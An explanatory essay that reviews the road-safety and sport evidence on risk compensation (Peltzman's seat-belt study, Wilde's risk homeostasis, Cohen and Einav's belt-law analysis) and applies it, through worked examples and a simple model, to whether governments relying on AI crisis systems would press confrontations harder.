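# Risk compensation: the evidence from road safety and sport, and what it implies for leaders who rely on AI in a crisis

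## What is risk compensation, and why apply it to leaders who rely on AI?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people who feel better protected to take more risks, which offsets part of the protection. A driver with better brakes may go faster, and a cyclist who puts on a helmet may then choose a steeper hill. Researchers have looked for it mostly on roads and in sport, and they still disagree about how common it is and how much it reduces safety. By the same reasoning, a leader who believes that an AI system will keep a confrontation with another state from escalating may start more confrontations or press harder in them.

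Escalation means a rise in the violence or stakes of such a confrontation. An AI crisis system is an AI system that advises on or carries out a government's moves in a confrontation, and that the government expects to keep the confrontation from growing into a larger war. Emboldenment means that a government becomes readier to start or press a confrontation because it feels protected. Whether we can learn anything about emboldenment from drivers depends on exactly what drivers do, and the literature on them uses several terms loosely.

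### Compensation, homeostasis and moral hazard

In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund described risk compensation as people "using up" their additional safety through riskier actions. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes a 1938 paper which argued that a driver with better brakes soon learns the new stopping distance and leaves only the same relative margin as before. People also take more care when they have less protection. The economist David Henderson, in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, recalls driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his young daughter asked to undo her seat belt and reach for a book. He let her, slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely.

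The Peltzman effect is risk compensation in response to a safety rule or device. It is named after Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist whose 1975 study of American car safety rules found no fall in total highway deaths. His later account is more modest than the claim that safety devices do no good, which is easily read into the name. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with his university's business school, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would tell an undergraduate to redo, though he still thought it a provocative answer to a well-posed question. He said he had never told anyone not to wear a belt, and he called the idea that he was against belts ridiculous. He still expects some offsetting behaviour from any rule, because a rule stops people from doing what they would otherwise do but leaves their reasons for wanting to do it in place.

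His claim that the critics accept this and argue only about the size of the response is not quite fair to all of them. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, judged, on what he admitted was weak evidence, that a law requiring drivers to wear seat belts was more likely to make them careful than careless. Peltzman's own wording in 1975 was sometimes cautious. The abstract of his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, published that December, describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". Peltzman (2011) returned to the idea in *Offsetting Behavior, Medical Breakthroughs, and Breakdowns*, looking for the same pattern after the arrival of antibiotics and new treatments for heart disease.

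Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the 1975 results, notes in an Econlib post that Peltzman was asking whether the law had achieved its goal of fewer deaths and injuries, not weighing all its costs and benefits. Someone who drives faster in a safer car arrives sooner, and Henderson counts that as a benefit. A leader who presses harder in a dispute may likewise win a concession. People may see such gains as worth the lost safety, which is one reason to expect them to take more risk.

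The psychologist Gerald Wilde developed a much stronger theory, risk homeostasis, which holds that people have a fixed level of accepted risk and return to it after any change in protection. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. People estimate the risk they are running, compare it with the level they accept, and adjust their conduct until the two match. The resulting accidents later influence their next estimate. On this theory, if cigarettes were half as deadly, smokers would smoke twice as many, and the risk of death per smoker would stay the same. Only a change in the accepted level of risk could bring a lasting improvement.

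Risk compensation is observable behaviour, while risk homeostasis is a theory of why people compensate and by how much. Vrolix notes that Peltzman's theory leaves the size of the response open, while Wilde's predicts that it will cancel a safety measure's benefit almost completely. A study that finds half the benefit lost therefore supports risk compensation and counts against homeostasis. Evans thought such results had settled the matter long ago and compared the continuing debate to one about a flat earth. He allowed that a belted driver on a modern motorway might in some sense "feel" as safe as a driver on a country road in 1920. But a constant feeling of safety is not the same as a constant death rate, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure such a feeling.

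Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from nineteenth-century insurance and was vague from the start. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) quotes an 1885 complaint that it was "rather a jumble of ideas". Economists later narrowed it to changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer does not detect. For example, an owner with no intention of burning down his building may still leave out an expensive fire protection system because the insurer will pay for a fire.

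A driver who speeds up because he is wearing a seat belt is in a different position, since the belt makes his own injury less likely without passing any of the risk to an insurer. *Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2021) makes a similar point about proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. It argues that "direct risk compensation" is often a better name than the critics' term, "moral hazard", because no higher authority is shielding the people who take the risk. Leaders can be in both positions at once. They may act more boldly because they trust an AI crisis system, which is risk compensation, and also because they know that soldiers and civilians will do most of the dying, which is a moral hazard that existed before AI.

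### The engineering effect and the offset

The engineering effect is the reduction in harm that a device would bring if nobody changed their behaviour. The offset is the share of that reduction lost because behaviour did change. At 0% nothing is lost, at 100% the benefit is gone, and above 100% the device backfires and people are worse off than without it. Evans puts the relation in one line:

actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × engineering effect

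Here *f* stands for the response of road users. It is 0 if they do not respond and −1 if their response wipes out the benefit. A positive *f* means that people became more careful and gained more than the engineers had promised, a possibility that the term "risk compensation" does not cover. The offset is *f* with the sign reversed, written as a percentage.

Suppose engineers expect a new guardrail to cut driver deaths by 10%, from 100 to 90. If 94 drivers die instead, the actual cut is 6%, *f* is −0.4, and the guardrail has lost 40% of its expected effect.

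That figure measures an offset only if behaviour alone caused the shortfall. The engineers may have been too optimistic, or traffic may have grown. Comparisons between users and non-users also face the problem of selection, where the two groups already differed before anyone used the device and an analyst can mistake that difference for the device's effect. Evans describes drivers with competition licences from an American sports car club, who crashed more on ordinary roads than comparable drivers did. The extra skill may have made them bold, or perhaps bold people apply for racing licences and would have crashed even more without the training. Similarly, a government that buys an AI crisis system may already have been heading into more confrontations than its neighbours.

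An offset of 40% also makes drivers seem more reckless than they were. In the guardrail example, there were 94 deaths where the engineers expected 90, so the drivers' behaviour had raised the danger by only about 4%. The more effective a device is, the more extra risk people must take to cancel its benefit. If it halves deaths, they have to double the risk they run. The same holds for a system that makes each confrontation less likely to end in war, which is a reason to doubt that some added boldness must always outweigh a real improvement in safety.

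### Three questions

Arguments about risk compensation often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. One is whether behaviour changes at all, which researchers can test by measuring speeds or the gaps between cars. The other is whether it changes enough to cancel the protection. Behaviour can change while deaths still fall a great deal. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) complain that the debate on masks had treated compensation as all or nothing, with no room for an effect that is real but too small to matter much. They found roughly that kind of effect. People stood closer when a mask was present, but never close enough to cancel its protection, even on assumptions chosen to make that more likely.

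Only measurement can settle whether the change in behaviour cancels the benefit. Cafe Hayek's *What Peltzman Found* (2006) stresses that this was true even in Peltzman's own argument. Seat belts might lead to more crashes but make each one less deadly, and theory alone could not show which effect would be larger. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) later reached a different answer from Peltzman's. It found some offsetting behaviour in American data, but the engineering effects of the devices appeared to far outweigh it.

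Risk compensation can also shift harm to other people. A seat belt doesn't protect a pedestrian hit by a faster car. Researchers therefore track deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car as a sign of how dangerously people are driving. Peltzman's study is famous partly for this shift. A host of Chicago Booth Review's podcast episode *Why Trump Is Deregulating in the Wrong Way*, which had Peltzman as its guest, summed it up as drivers transferring some of the danger from themselves to others. A rule that shifts danger this way can still save lives overall, but it is then open to the objection that it is unfair.

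All three questions also apply to governments. A government with an AI crisis system might make more threats, yet wars might still become rarer because the system worked well. Or the large states that own such systems might become safer while the fighting moved to smaller states that have none.

### Real and believed protection from an AI system

An AI crisis system could protect a government by warning of an attack or a dangerous turn in events, predicting how a rival will respond to a move, recommending a move, or choosing when to make it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists prediction and recommendation among the future political uses of language models, along with summarising documents. Armed forces already use AI to support decisions, though for narrower tasks. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) mentions the United States using AI to speed up its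 targeting in the war against Iran.

There is a serious case that relying on AI in a crisis would make the world safer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are on the whole worried about AI and war, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) they grant that a very capable system might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions. Fewer conflicts would then start from misperception and miscalculation.

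*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) contains the published argument closest to the claim about leaders. Before acting, a decision-maker could ask an AI system what response it would recommend to the planned action, and could expect the rival's system to suggest something similar. Both sides would misjudge each other less. They could also "toe the line", going as far as possible without provoking escalation. The paper presents this as an advantage, and it may be one. But it is also what risk compensation would look like in a crisis, because the leader uses the better forecast to go closer to the point of escalation, much as a driver uses better brakes to go faster. The remaining safety margin then depends on the accuracy of the forecast. The paper also warns that adversaries can manipulate AI models, and advises against giving the models much authority.

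People respond to believed protection, the amount of safety they think a device gives, rather than to the protection it really gives. Evans knew of no case in which road users had measurably responded to a safety change they could not see. Most drivers do not know that there are beams inside their car doors, so the beams do not tempt them to drive faster. In the laboratory part of their study, Aranguren and colleagues asked 64 people to approach a virtual character, with and without a mask, and to estimate the chance of infection. Those who thought the mask lowered that chance the most also reduced their distance the most. For someone whose estimate was the same with and without the mask, the statistical model showed no credible change in distance.

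A safety measure is dangerous when people believe it protects them but it doesn't. Evans describes a five-year American comparison of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Drivers hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. Relative to the number of people crossing, the rate was about twice as high on the painted crossings. Evans's explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel safe while drivers took no extra care. The painted crossings may also have differed in other ways, so the paint might not explain the whole difference.

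Leaders could make the same mistake as the pedestrians. Rendall and colleagues warn that decision-makers who fail to see the limits of AI may come to rely on it too much, including in crises. Some of those limits are hard to see. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that a leader in a crisis often needs to imagine the rival's position, or to slow things down until tempers cool, so AI's speed and lack of emotion can be limits even though they look like strengths. Leaders may also have little chance to correct their mistakes. Even in Wilde's theory, a lasting gap between the risk people accept and the risk they run can arise only if they keep misjudging the risk. Experience on the road should correct some false beliefs, but serious confrontations between states are, fortunately, too rare to teach leaders much.

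An example with invented numbers shows how much the belief matters. Suppose a government enters ten confrontations in a decade, each with a 5% chance of ending in war, for an average of 0.5 wars. An AI crisis system that halves the chance lowers the average to 0.25. If the government trusts the system and enters fourteen confrontations instead of ten, the average rises to 0.35, which offsets 40% of the reduction but is still below the original 0.5. If the system does nothing and the government trusts it just as much, the average is 0.7, so the system's only effect is to add 0.2 wars to the original average.

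## How can better protection lead people to take more risk?

Economists explain risk compensation as a trade-off between safety and speed. A driver gives up some safety by driving fast. A device that makes driving less deadly reduces how much he gives up, so he drives faster. In 1975 Peltzman described drivers as choosing between the probability of death and what he called "driving intensity", much as workers choose between leisure and income. Intensity meant speed and thrills, but later writers broadened the term. One of them, cited by Vrolix, also included letting teenagers drive, setting out in dangerous weather and driving while tired or drunk.

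### Protection as a price cut

A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, turns this idea into a small model. A driver who accepts more risk can drive more intensively, and better safety features give him more intensity for the same risk:

intensity = safety features × accident risk

The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, and the chapter models his satisfaction as intensity × (1 − risk). With safety features of 1, he is most satisfied at an intensity of 0.5 and a risk of 50%. (The chapter uses unrealistically high risks to make its graphs readable.) If the car's safety features double, an engineer who expects him to drive as before predicts a risk of 25%. But he is now most satisfied if he doubles his intensity to 1, which keeps his risk at 50% and offsets 100% of the predicted reduction.

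Better protection makes intense driving less dangerous, which tempts the driver to take more risk. It also leaves him better off overall, which leads him to choose somewhat more safety. In this example the two effects cancel exactly only because of the formula chosen for his satisfaction. Drivers with other tastes might keep some of the extra safety.

The same chapter repeats a proposal by the economist Armen Alchian to fit every steering wheel with a spear pointing at the driver's heart. He was confident this would reduce tailgating, and it surely would. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans gives the similar example of a car full of dynamite set to explode at the smallest impact, but he draws a narrower lesson. The dynamite makes death a real possibility to the driver, whereas in ordinary driving death is a remote, abstract prospect. A seat belt that makes it even more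 remote may not change what the driver is thinking about.

Evans also doubts that drivers weigh risk against time at all. He finds it implausible that people who leave work, wait for a slow lift and amble to their cars then start trading a risk of death for a few seconds. He also does not think that a drunk driver in the early hours of Sunday is working out whether to get home at 1:42 or 1:45.

These objections weaken the claim that people calculate risk exactly more than they weaken the general idea of risk compensation. A driver can speed up because the car feels steady, without computing anything. But he has to notice the protection and have some sense of how much it helps. Crashes are rare, people judge small probabilities badly, and a new rule takes time to learn about, so he may respond late, too strongly or not at all. A leader has staff to do the calculations, but they too would have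 few real cases to go on.

### Risk homeostasis and the trouble with testing it

Wilde's theory begins with the level of risk that people accept. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor write in *Risk homeostasis theory* that this level depends on the benefits and drawbacks of both cautious and dangerous behaviour, and changes when any of these change. Wilde therefore wanted governments to reward drivers who behave safely or avoid crashes and to punish those who don't.

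The favourite evidence of Wilde's supporters is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Traffic deaths and injuries fell sharply and immediately, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, sets out the arguments on both sides. The case for the theory is that drivers were unusually careful until they learned that the risks were lower than they had thought. The episode is good evidence that people respond to the danger they believe they are in, but weaker evidence that they accept a fixed level of risk, because deaths would also have returned to normal if drivers had simply got used to the new side of the road.

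The main objection is that nobody has explained how to measure the accepted level of risk. If deaths fall after a safety measure and stay down, critics can say the theory has failed, while supporters can say people now accept less risk. Hoyes and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, admit that it allows the first response to a change to be too small, too large or exactly right, so that any short-term finding would fit it.

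Evans thinks the long-term data refute the theory. American road deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and he argues that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours of travel could remove the gap. He complains that the theory's defenders gave up its observable claims one by one as the evidence went against them. They could still say that the risk Americans accept fell by nine-tenths, but then the theory would be little help in predicting the effect of the next safety measure.

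Hoyes and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems by using a driving simulator. Seventy people each drove in two conditions. In one, the cars ahead moved at 20 to 30 miles an hour, and in the other at 30 to 40, which left less time to overtake before an oncoming car arrived. Drivers in the more dangerous condition made fewer risky overtakes and hit fewer other vehicles. After only ten minutes of driving, they had more than made up for the added danger.

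I would not treat this result as strong support for homeostasis. The drivers also went faster and followed more closely in the dangerous condition, which is the opposite of compensation. And people have less reason to overtake a faster car. The researchers saw this problem and addressed it partly by asking two pilot participants, who both thought the condition with less time was more hazardous.

### A model in which better protection backfires

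In *Notes on risk compensation*, Philip Trammell (2024) built a model in which a perfectly rational person ends up in more danger because his protection improved. The model is about an AI laboratory deciding how capable a system to release, given the safety work that others have done. Trammell notes that the formulas would fit anyone who risks one fixed bad outcome for a gain that grows the more boldly they act. But he does not discuss governments or crises, so applying the model to a leader goes beyond his argument.

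For a leader, the model has three quantities:

- *C* is how hard he presses, with 0 meaning that he does not press at all.
- *S* is how well the AI crisis system protects him.
- *k* is the value he puts on not pressing, on a scale where catastrophe is worth 0.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), where exp stands for the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance is 100% when he does not press. It falls as he presses harder, and it falls more slowly if the system is good. If he avoids catastrophe, he gets *k* + *C*. He therefore chooses *C* to maximise

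(*k* + *C*) × exp(−*C*/*S*)

As he presses harder, his prize grows at a proportional rate of 1/(*k* + *C*) and his chance of collecting it falls at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. He stops pressing harder when the two rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is no greater than *k*, the danger outweighs the gain from the start, so he does not press.

Let *k* be 1. With protection of 2, the leader chooses *C* = 1 and has a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With protection of 4, he chooses *C* = 3 and his chance drops to 47%. If he had kept *C* at 1, the better system would have raised his chance to 78%. In road safety terms, the engineering effect alone would have cut the risk of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. Instead the risk rose to 53%, because the increase in *C* offset nearly 180% of that cut.

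| Real protection | Protection he believes in | Limit on pressing | How hard he presses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | His expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | none | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 4 | none | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 78% | 1.56 |
| 2 | 4 | none | 3 | 22% | 0.89 |

The leader in the third row has a higher expected payoff than before, because the larger prize more than makes up for the lower chance of getting it. He has therefore made no mistake, but people who care only about avoiding a war would prefer that he had kept the worse system.

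### Which assumptions produce the result

Better protection makes catastrophe more likely only if *k* is positive, meaning that the leader would rather not press than suffer a catastrophe. When protection doubles, he presses until *k* + *C* has doubled too. Since *k* stays fixed, *C* has to more than double, so his boldness grows faster than his protection. If *k* is 0, the two grow at the same rate, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37% however good the system is. Risk homeostasis predicts the same result, but here it comes from ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. If *k* is negative, better protection makes catastrophe less likely. *k* might be negative for a leader who expects to be overthrown and killed if he backs down.

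The model also assumes that the leader can always gain by pressing harder, which is much less realistic. A neighbour has only so much territory to give up. If *C* cannot exceed 1, a leader with protection of 4 stops at 1 and has the 78% chance in the table. Further improvements in protection then make him safer, because he has nothing more to gain by pressing harder.

With such a limit, safety first falls and then rises as protection improves. Trammell gives the example of aeroplanes. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Making them safe enough to use therefore led to more crashes. Once people were flying, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, since passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying.

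So the model predicts strong compensation where people would do much more of something if they were less afraid. Trammell suggests that heroin kills fewer people than alcohol largely because its danger keeps most people away from it, and that it might kill more if it became exactly as safe as alcohol. How much a leader would compensate depends on what restrains him now. If he wants to seize a province and only the fear of a wider war stops him, a system that reduces that fear could lead him to take much more risk, but it would have very little effect on a leader who wants nothing from his neighbours.

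The exact formula for danger also matters. Under exp(−*C*/*S*), protection reduces the risk added by pressing harder, so doubling it lets the leader press twice as hard at the same risk. In a reply to a reader, Trammell tries 1 − *C*²/*S* instead, under which a little pressing adds almost no risk but the danger then climbs quickly. With *k* = 1, raising protection from 2 to 4 under this formula lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 85% to 81%, so protection still backfires, but only slightly. He also says that his results hold for *S*/(*C* + *S*), which appears to be a slip. With that formula, whenever *S* exceeds *k*, every increase in *C* raises the leader's payoff, so he would press without limit.

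The worst outcome in the table comes from overestimating protection. A leader with protection of 2 who believes it is 4 chooses *C* = 3, and his chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 22%. His expected payoff is 0.89, less than the 1 he would get by not pressing at all, so he loses even by his own standards. Underestimating protection makes catastrophe less likely. A leader with protection of 4 who believes it is 2 chooses *C* = 1 and has a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe, as good as under the limit.

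In the model, however, misplaced trust is not the reason protection backfires. Suppose the leader always believes the system is twice as good as it is. An improvement from 2 to 4 then lowers his chance from 22% to 17%, just as it lowered the chance of a leader with accurate beliefs. Overconfidence strengthens the response to an improvement only when trust grows faster than real protection, which could happen if a system performed well in exercises that were easier than a real crisis.

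Trammell thinks compensation is usually partial. He writes that measured safety efforts mostly seem to help, because people are often near the limit of what they could gain and because they take time to adjust. A leader may need years to trust a new system enough to act on it, and until then has better protection without taking more risk because of it. The model also leaves out how a rival would react, which matters a great deal between states.

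### Entering a confrontation and pressing in it

A person can take more risk by entering more dangerous situations or by behaving more dangerously in them. Wilde's theory allows for both. Hoyes and colleagues list three ways the theory says people can adjust to danger on the road: driving differently, switching to another form of transport, or staying at home. A motorcyclist who sees rain, for example, may slow down or take the train instead. In *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, Bjoernskau also asks whether drivers compensate before a trip or during it.

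A study that measures only speed will miss the extra trips people take because they feel better protected. It could find that drivers with a new device are no more reckless than before, even though more of them now set out on icy nights. Similarly, a study of how leaders behave in crises would miss the extra crises they enter if it ignored how the crises began. In Trammell's model, a leader enters a crisis when *S* rises above *k* and presses harder with each improvement after that.

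The two kinds of risk multiply. In the earlier invented example, the government entered more confrontations but was still safer, because the system had halved the chance of war in each one to 2.5%. If the government also pressed harder and so raised that chance to about 3.6%, the average number of wars would return to the original 0.5. Neither change looks large by itself, but together they would cancel the system's benefit even though it works as promised.

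### Softening a crash and avoiding one

Seat belts and airbags reduce injuries in a crash, while good brakes and tyres help the driver avoid one. Several researchers whom Vrolix reviews expect drivers to compensate more for devices that help them avoid a crash. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* says that better brakes "invite" people to drive faster, while shatterproof windscreens do not.

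Evans describes an experiment in which drivers took more risk when they could feel that their car accelerated faster. Drivers in a stationary car had to decide the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could switch the stationary car between normal and restricted acceleration, and the drivers practised with each setting first. Normal acceleration gave them an extra half-second of safety, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it, or about 74%, by accepting shorter gaps. Swedish drivers with studded tyres also took a bend faster than those without, but they still kept a larger margin against skidding.

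One explanation is that drivers respond to changes they can feel. A driver feels better brakes every time he stops, but he doesn't feel an airbag until he crashes. Evans adds that people respond more to how likely something unpleasant is than to how bad it would be. He thinks the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the link between speed and death. Even if a crash is softer, the driver still faces a repair bill and lost time, so he still has reasons to avoid it.

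The simple price theory does not easily explain why drivers would respond mainly to better brakes, which make crashes less likely. The chance of dying on a trip is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance that the crash is fatal. Halving either one halves the risk of death, so a driver who cared only about that risk would respond equally to both. If drivers do respond mainly to brakes, they are reacting to what they can feel or to the other consequences of crashing.

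An AI crisis system could resemble either brakes or an airbag, depending on what counts as the crash. If the crash is a war, a system that warns a leader off a dangerous move is like good brakes. If the crash is the confrontation itself, a system that keeps it small is more like an airbag. The feedback is also mixed, because a leader would rarely see the system contain a real crisis but might consult it every week on minor disputes and come to trust it there. That regular use would make the system feel much more like brakes, even though success in minor disputes is weak evidence of how it would perform near a war.

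### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging whether people will compensate for a particular safety measure. Vrolix gives them as rules of thumb, each of which says when compensation is unlikely:

- **People notice the measure.** A driver will probably not respond to a change he is unaware of.
- **It affects them.** It may make the task easier, change their attitude or make them feel safer. Some people will feel safer with a device that leaves others unmoved.
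- **They have a reason to change.** A driver who is in no hurry gains little from going faster.
- **They are free to change.** Drivers have a lot of freedom, because the police enforce most traffic laws only loosely.

A leader who commissions an AI crisis system and hears its advice in briefings would certainly notice it. Whether it affects him depends on how much he trusts it, and a leader who regards it as just one more opinion may feel no safer. His reasons to change his behavior depend on what he wants from the rival. Vrolix's review also includes a point from the road safety researcher Elvik, that people are more likely to respond to a measure if they had already adjusted to the danger it reduces. For example, drivers who slowed down for a narrow road speed up when the authorities widen it. A leader who has been holding back for fear of war is in the same position, and Trammell's model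 predicts the strongest response from such a leader.

Freedom to act probably varies most between governments. A prime minister who needs the consent of a cabinet, a parliament and allies has less room to turn confidence into threats than a ruler who needs no one's consent. In the model, such constraints work like the limit on *C*. With protection of 4, a constrained leader keeps his 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while an unconstrained leader with the same system would reduce it to 47%.

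## Did seat belts make drivers more dangerous?

Peltzman's 1975 study started the argument over seat belts, although it also covered other safety devices. In the mid to late 1960s the American government required carmakers to fit belts for every occupant. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), it also required energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that without these devices 20% more people would die on the roads each year. Peltzman checked that figure against actual deaths.

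### How Peltzman reached his result

Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He worked out how the death rate had varied with economic conditions and other influences before regulation, and projected that pattern into the years after it. If the engineers were right, actual deaths should have been about a sixth below the projection, or 100 for every 120 projected. In his interview with Chicago Booth, Peltzman recalls that the research assistant who made the comparison couldn't find any benefit.

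Deaths also seemed to have shifted from car occupants to pedestrians. Fewer occupants died than the projection implied, but more pedestrians did, and there were more nonfatal accidents. Risk compensation would produce this pattern.

Peltzman was less sure of this shift than of his finding on total deaths. In his abstract, which LibreTexts reprints, he acknowledged that the shift appeared when he compared years but not when he compared places. The result he put forward "most confidently" was that regulation had not affected the highway death rate.

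The death rate could have stayed flat without drivers becoming more reckless. The abstract mentions another possible reason, that people wanted safer cars and would have bought some of them without a law. The engineers may then have credited the rules with lives that those cars would have saved anyway, and that part of the missing benefit would have nothing to do with how people drove.

Many drivers also didn't wear their belts. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) puts national belt use at only 19% as late as 1985. A driver who isn't wearing a belt can hardly drive faster because of it. Most of any response in Peltzman's data must therefore have come from the minority who wore belts, or have been a response to devices such as the padded panel, which work without the driver's help.

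### The first critics

The projection was the weak point. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, which was published together with his reply, reconstructed his equations over time and found them unstable. An unstable equation can fit the past well and still give a useless forecast, and without a usable forecast there is nothing to compare the actual deaths with. The critique also argued that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily, left out important ones, and drawn conclusions about young drivers that did not match their accident record.

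In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Leon Robertson (1977) criticized the death rates Peltzman used. He argued that Peltzman had pooled groups he should have kept apart and had used poor stand-ins for things he could not measure directly. For example, Peltzman included motorcyclists among the people outside cars whose deaths he used to judge how dangerously motorists drove. But if more people take up motorcycling, more of them will die even if motorists drive as they did before.

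When Robertson adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the stand-in variables he thought distorted it, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths. He concluded that occupant deaths had fallen substantially, pedestrian deaths had not changed, and helmet laws had reduced deaths among motorcyclists.

Two re-estimates in the 1980s also found that the rules saved lives, but they differed on whether drivers responded by taking more risks. Crandall and Graham found some of this offsetting behaviour. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found "little or no evidence" of it.

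Further re-estimates could not have settled the question, because the federal rules took effect nationwide at about the same time. Any other change in American driving in those years could be mistaken for an effect of regulation, so the answer depended heavily on which other influences an analyst chose to include.

### Laws that arrived at different times

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts offered a better test. New York passed the first in December 1984, and by the end of 1995 every other state except New Hampshire had followed. Cohen and Einav's 2003 paper, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. It used death records and figures on belt use, which came mostly from surveys in which trained observers at randomly chosen junctions looked into passing cars.

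The earlier literature was inconsistent. One study of New Jersey found fewer deaths per accident after the state's law but significantly more accidents, as Peltzman's theory predicts. Other studies found that belt use was associated with more deaths among car occupants themselves. Garbacz saw almost no compensation in 1985 but accepted the theory in the early 1990s on evidence of this kind.

Cohen and Einav thought these results had cause and effect the wrong way round. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a state with icy roads may have both high belt use and many deaths. To avoid this problem, they used only the changes in belt use that the laws caused. The date of a law depends largely on politics. Opponents mostly argued about individual rights and police discrimination, and Cohen and Einav found no sign that a rise in deaths made a state more likely to pass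 a law. So if deaths change when a law raises belt use, the belts are the likely cause.

The choice of method changes the answer completely. These are their estimates of what goes with a 10% rise in belt use, for instance from 50% to 55% of people:

| Method | Deaths among car occupants | Deaths among non-occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing states with each other | up 1.1% | up 1.6% |
| Comparing each state with its own past | down 0.5% | down 1.2% |
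| Using only the changes in belt use that laws caused | down 1.3% | down 0.4% (not statistically significant) |

The third row is the most trustworthy, and it shows a clear fall in occupant deaths and no clear change in non-occupant deaths. The first row, taken literally, would mean that belts kill both the people who wear them and pedestrians. Cohen and Einav also looked at pedestrians alone, and at the number of accidents in 17 states over six years, and found no significant effect in either case.

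The estimated 0.4% fall in non-occupant deaths is imprecise, however, because only about 5,000 non-occupants died each year, against 35,000 occupants, and the numbers fluctuated. The margin of error runs from a fall of 2.8% to a rise of 2.0%. Suppose the true figure were a 2% rise, and that drivers had become more dangerous to themselves by the same amount. Belts alone would then have cut occupant deaths by about 3.3%, and riskier driving would have reduced that to 1.3%, an offset of about 60%. The study therefore rules out the complete offset that Peltzman reported in 1975, but not a large one.

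The evidence on total deaths is stronger. When Cohen and Einav measured deaths per mile directly instead of in percentages, their best estimate was a slight rise in deaths among non-occupants. If real, that rise amounts to about one extra non-occupant death for every seven occupants saved. At the upper end of the margin of error, the extra deaths would offset only about two-fifths of the lives saved.

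One of Cohen and Einav's results did not fit. When they compared deaths directly with American belt laws, without factoring in belt use, primary laws were associated with a statistically significant rise of about 9% in non-occupant deaths. A primary law lets the police stop a driver just for being unbelted, while a secondary law lets them fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the driver for something else.

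Cohen and Einav acknowledged that the rise in non-occupant deaths looked like a Peltzman effect at face value, but they doubted that it was one because it disappeared when they measured deaths per mile directly. Measuring percentage changes gives more weight to states where such deaths were rare to begin with, and only eight states had started with a primary law. They concluded that something they could not identify had increased non-occupant deaths in those states.

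### Why belts saved fewer lives than officials expected

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government estimated 5,536. If riskier driving explained the whole gap, it would offset between 45% and 75% of the lives the government expected to save.

But the gap can arise without any change in driving, because the people who obey a new belt law may be the ones who needed belts least. In a hypothetical state with equal numbers of careful and reckless drivers, none of whom wear belts, 100 careful drivers and 300 reckless ones die each year. After a belt law passes, all the careful drivers buckle up and none of the reckless ones do. If a belt halves the risk of death, 50 careful drivers die instead of 100, and total deaths fall from 400 to 350.

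An engineer who knew only that half the drivers had buckled up would have predicted a fall of 25%, but the actual fall is 12.5%. Riskier driving seems to have cancelled half the predicted benefit, although everyone is driving exactly as before. Similarly, if the most cautious governments were the first to adopt an AI crisis system, the number of wars would fall by less than its makers had promised, even if no leader became bolder.

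Evans calls this selective recruitment. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, he reports that once he allowed for it, the fall in deaths after belt laws matched the fall expected from the engineering effect. He estimates that drivers might have lost up to 10% of the benefit through carelessness or added up to 20% through extra care. That range looks too narrow, because it depends on estimates of how much more dangerous the unbelted drivers were, and a slightly different estimate would leave room for more compensation.

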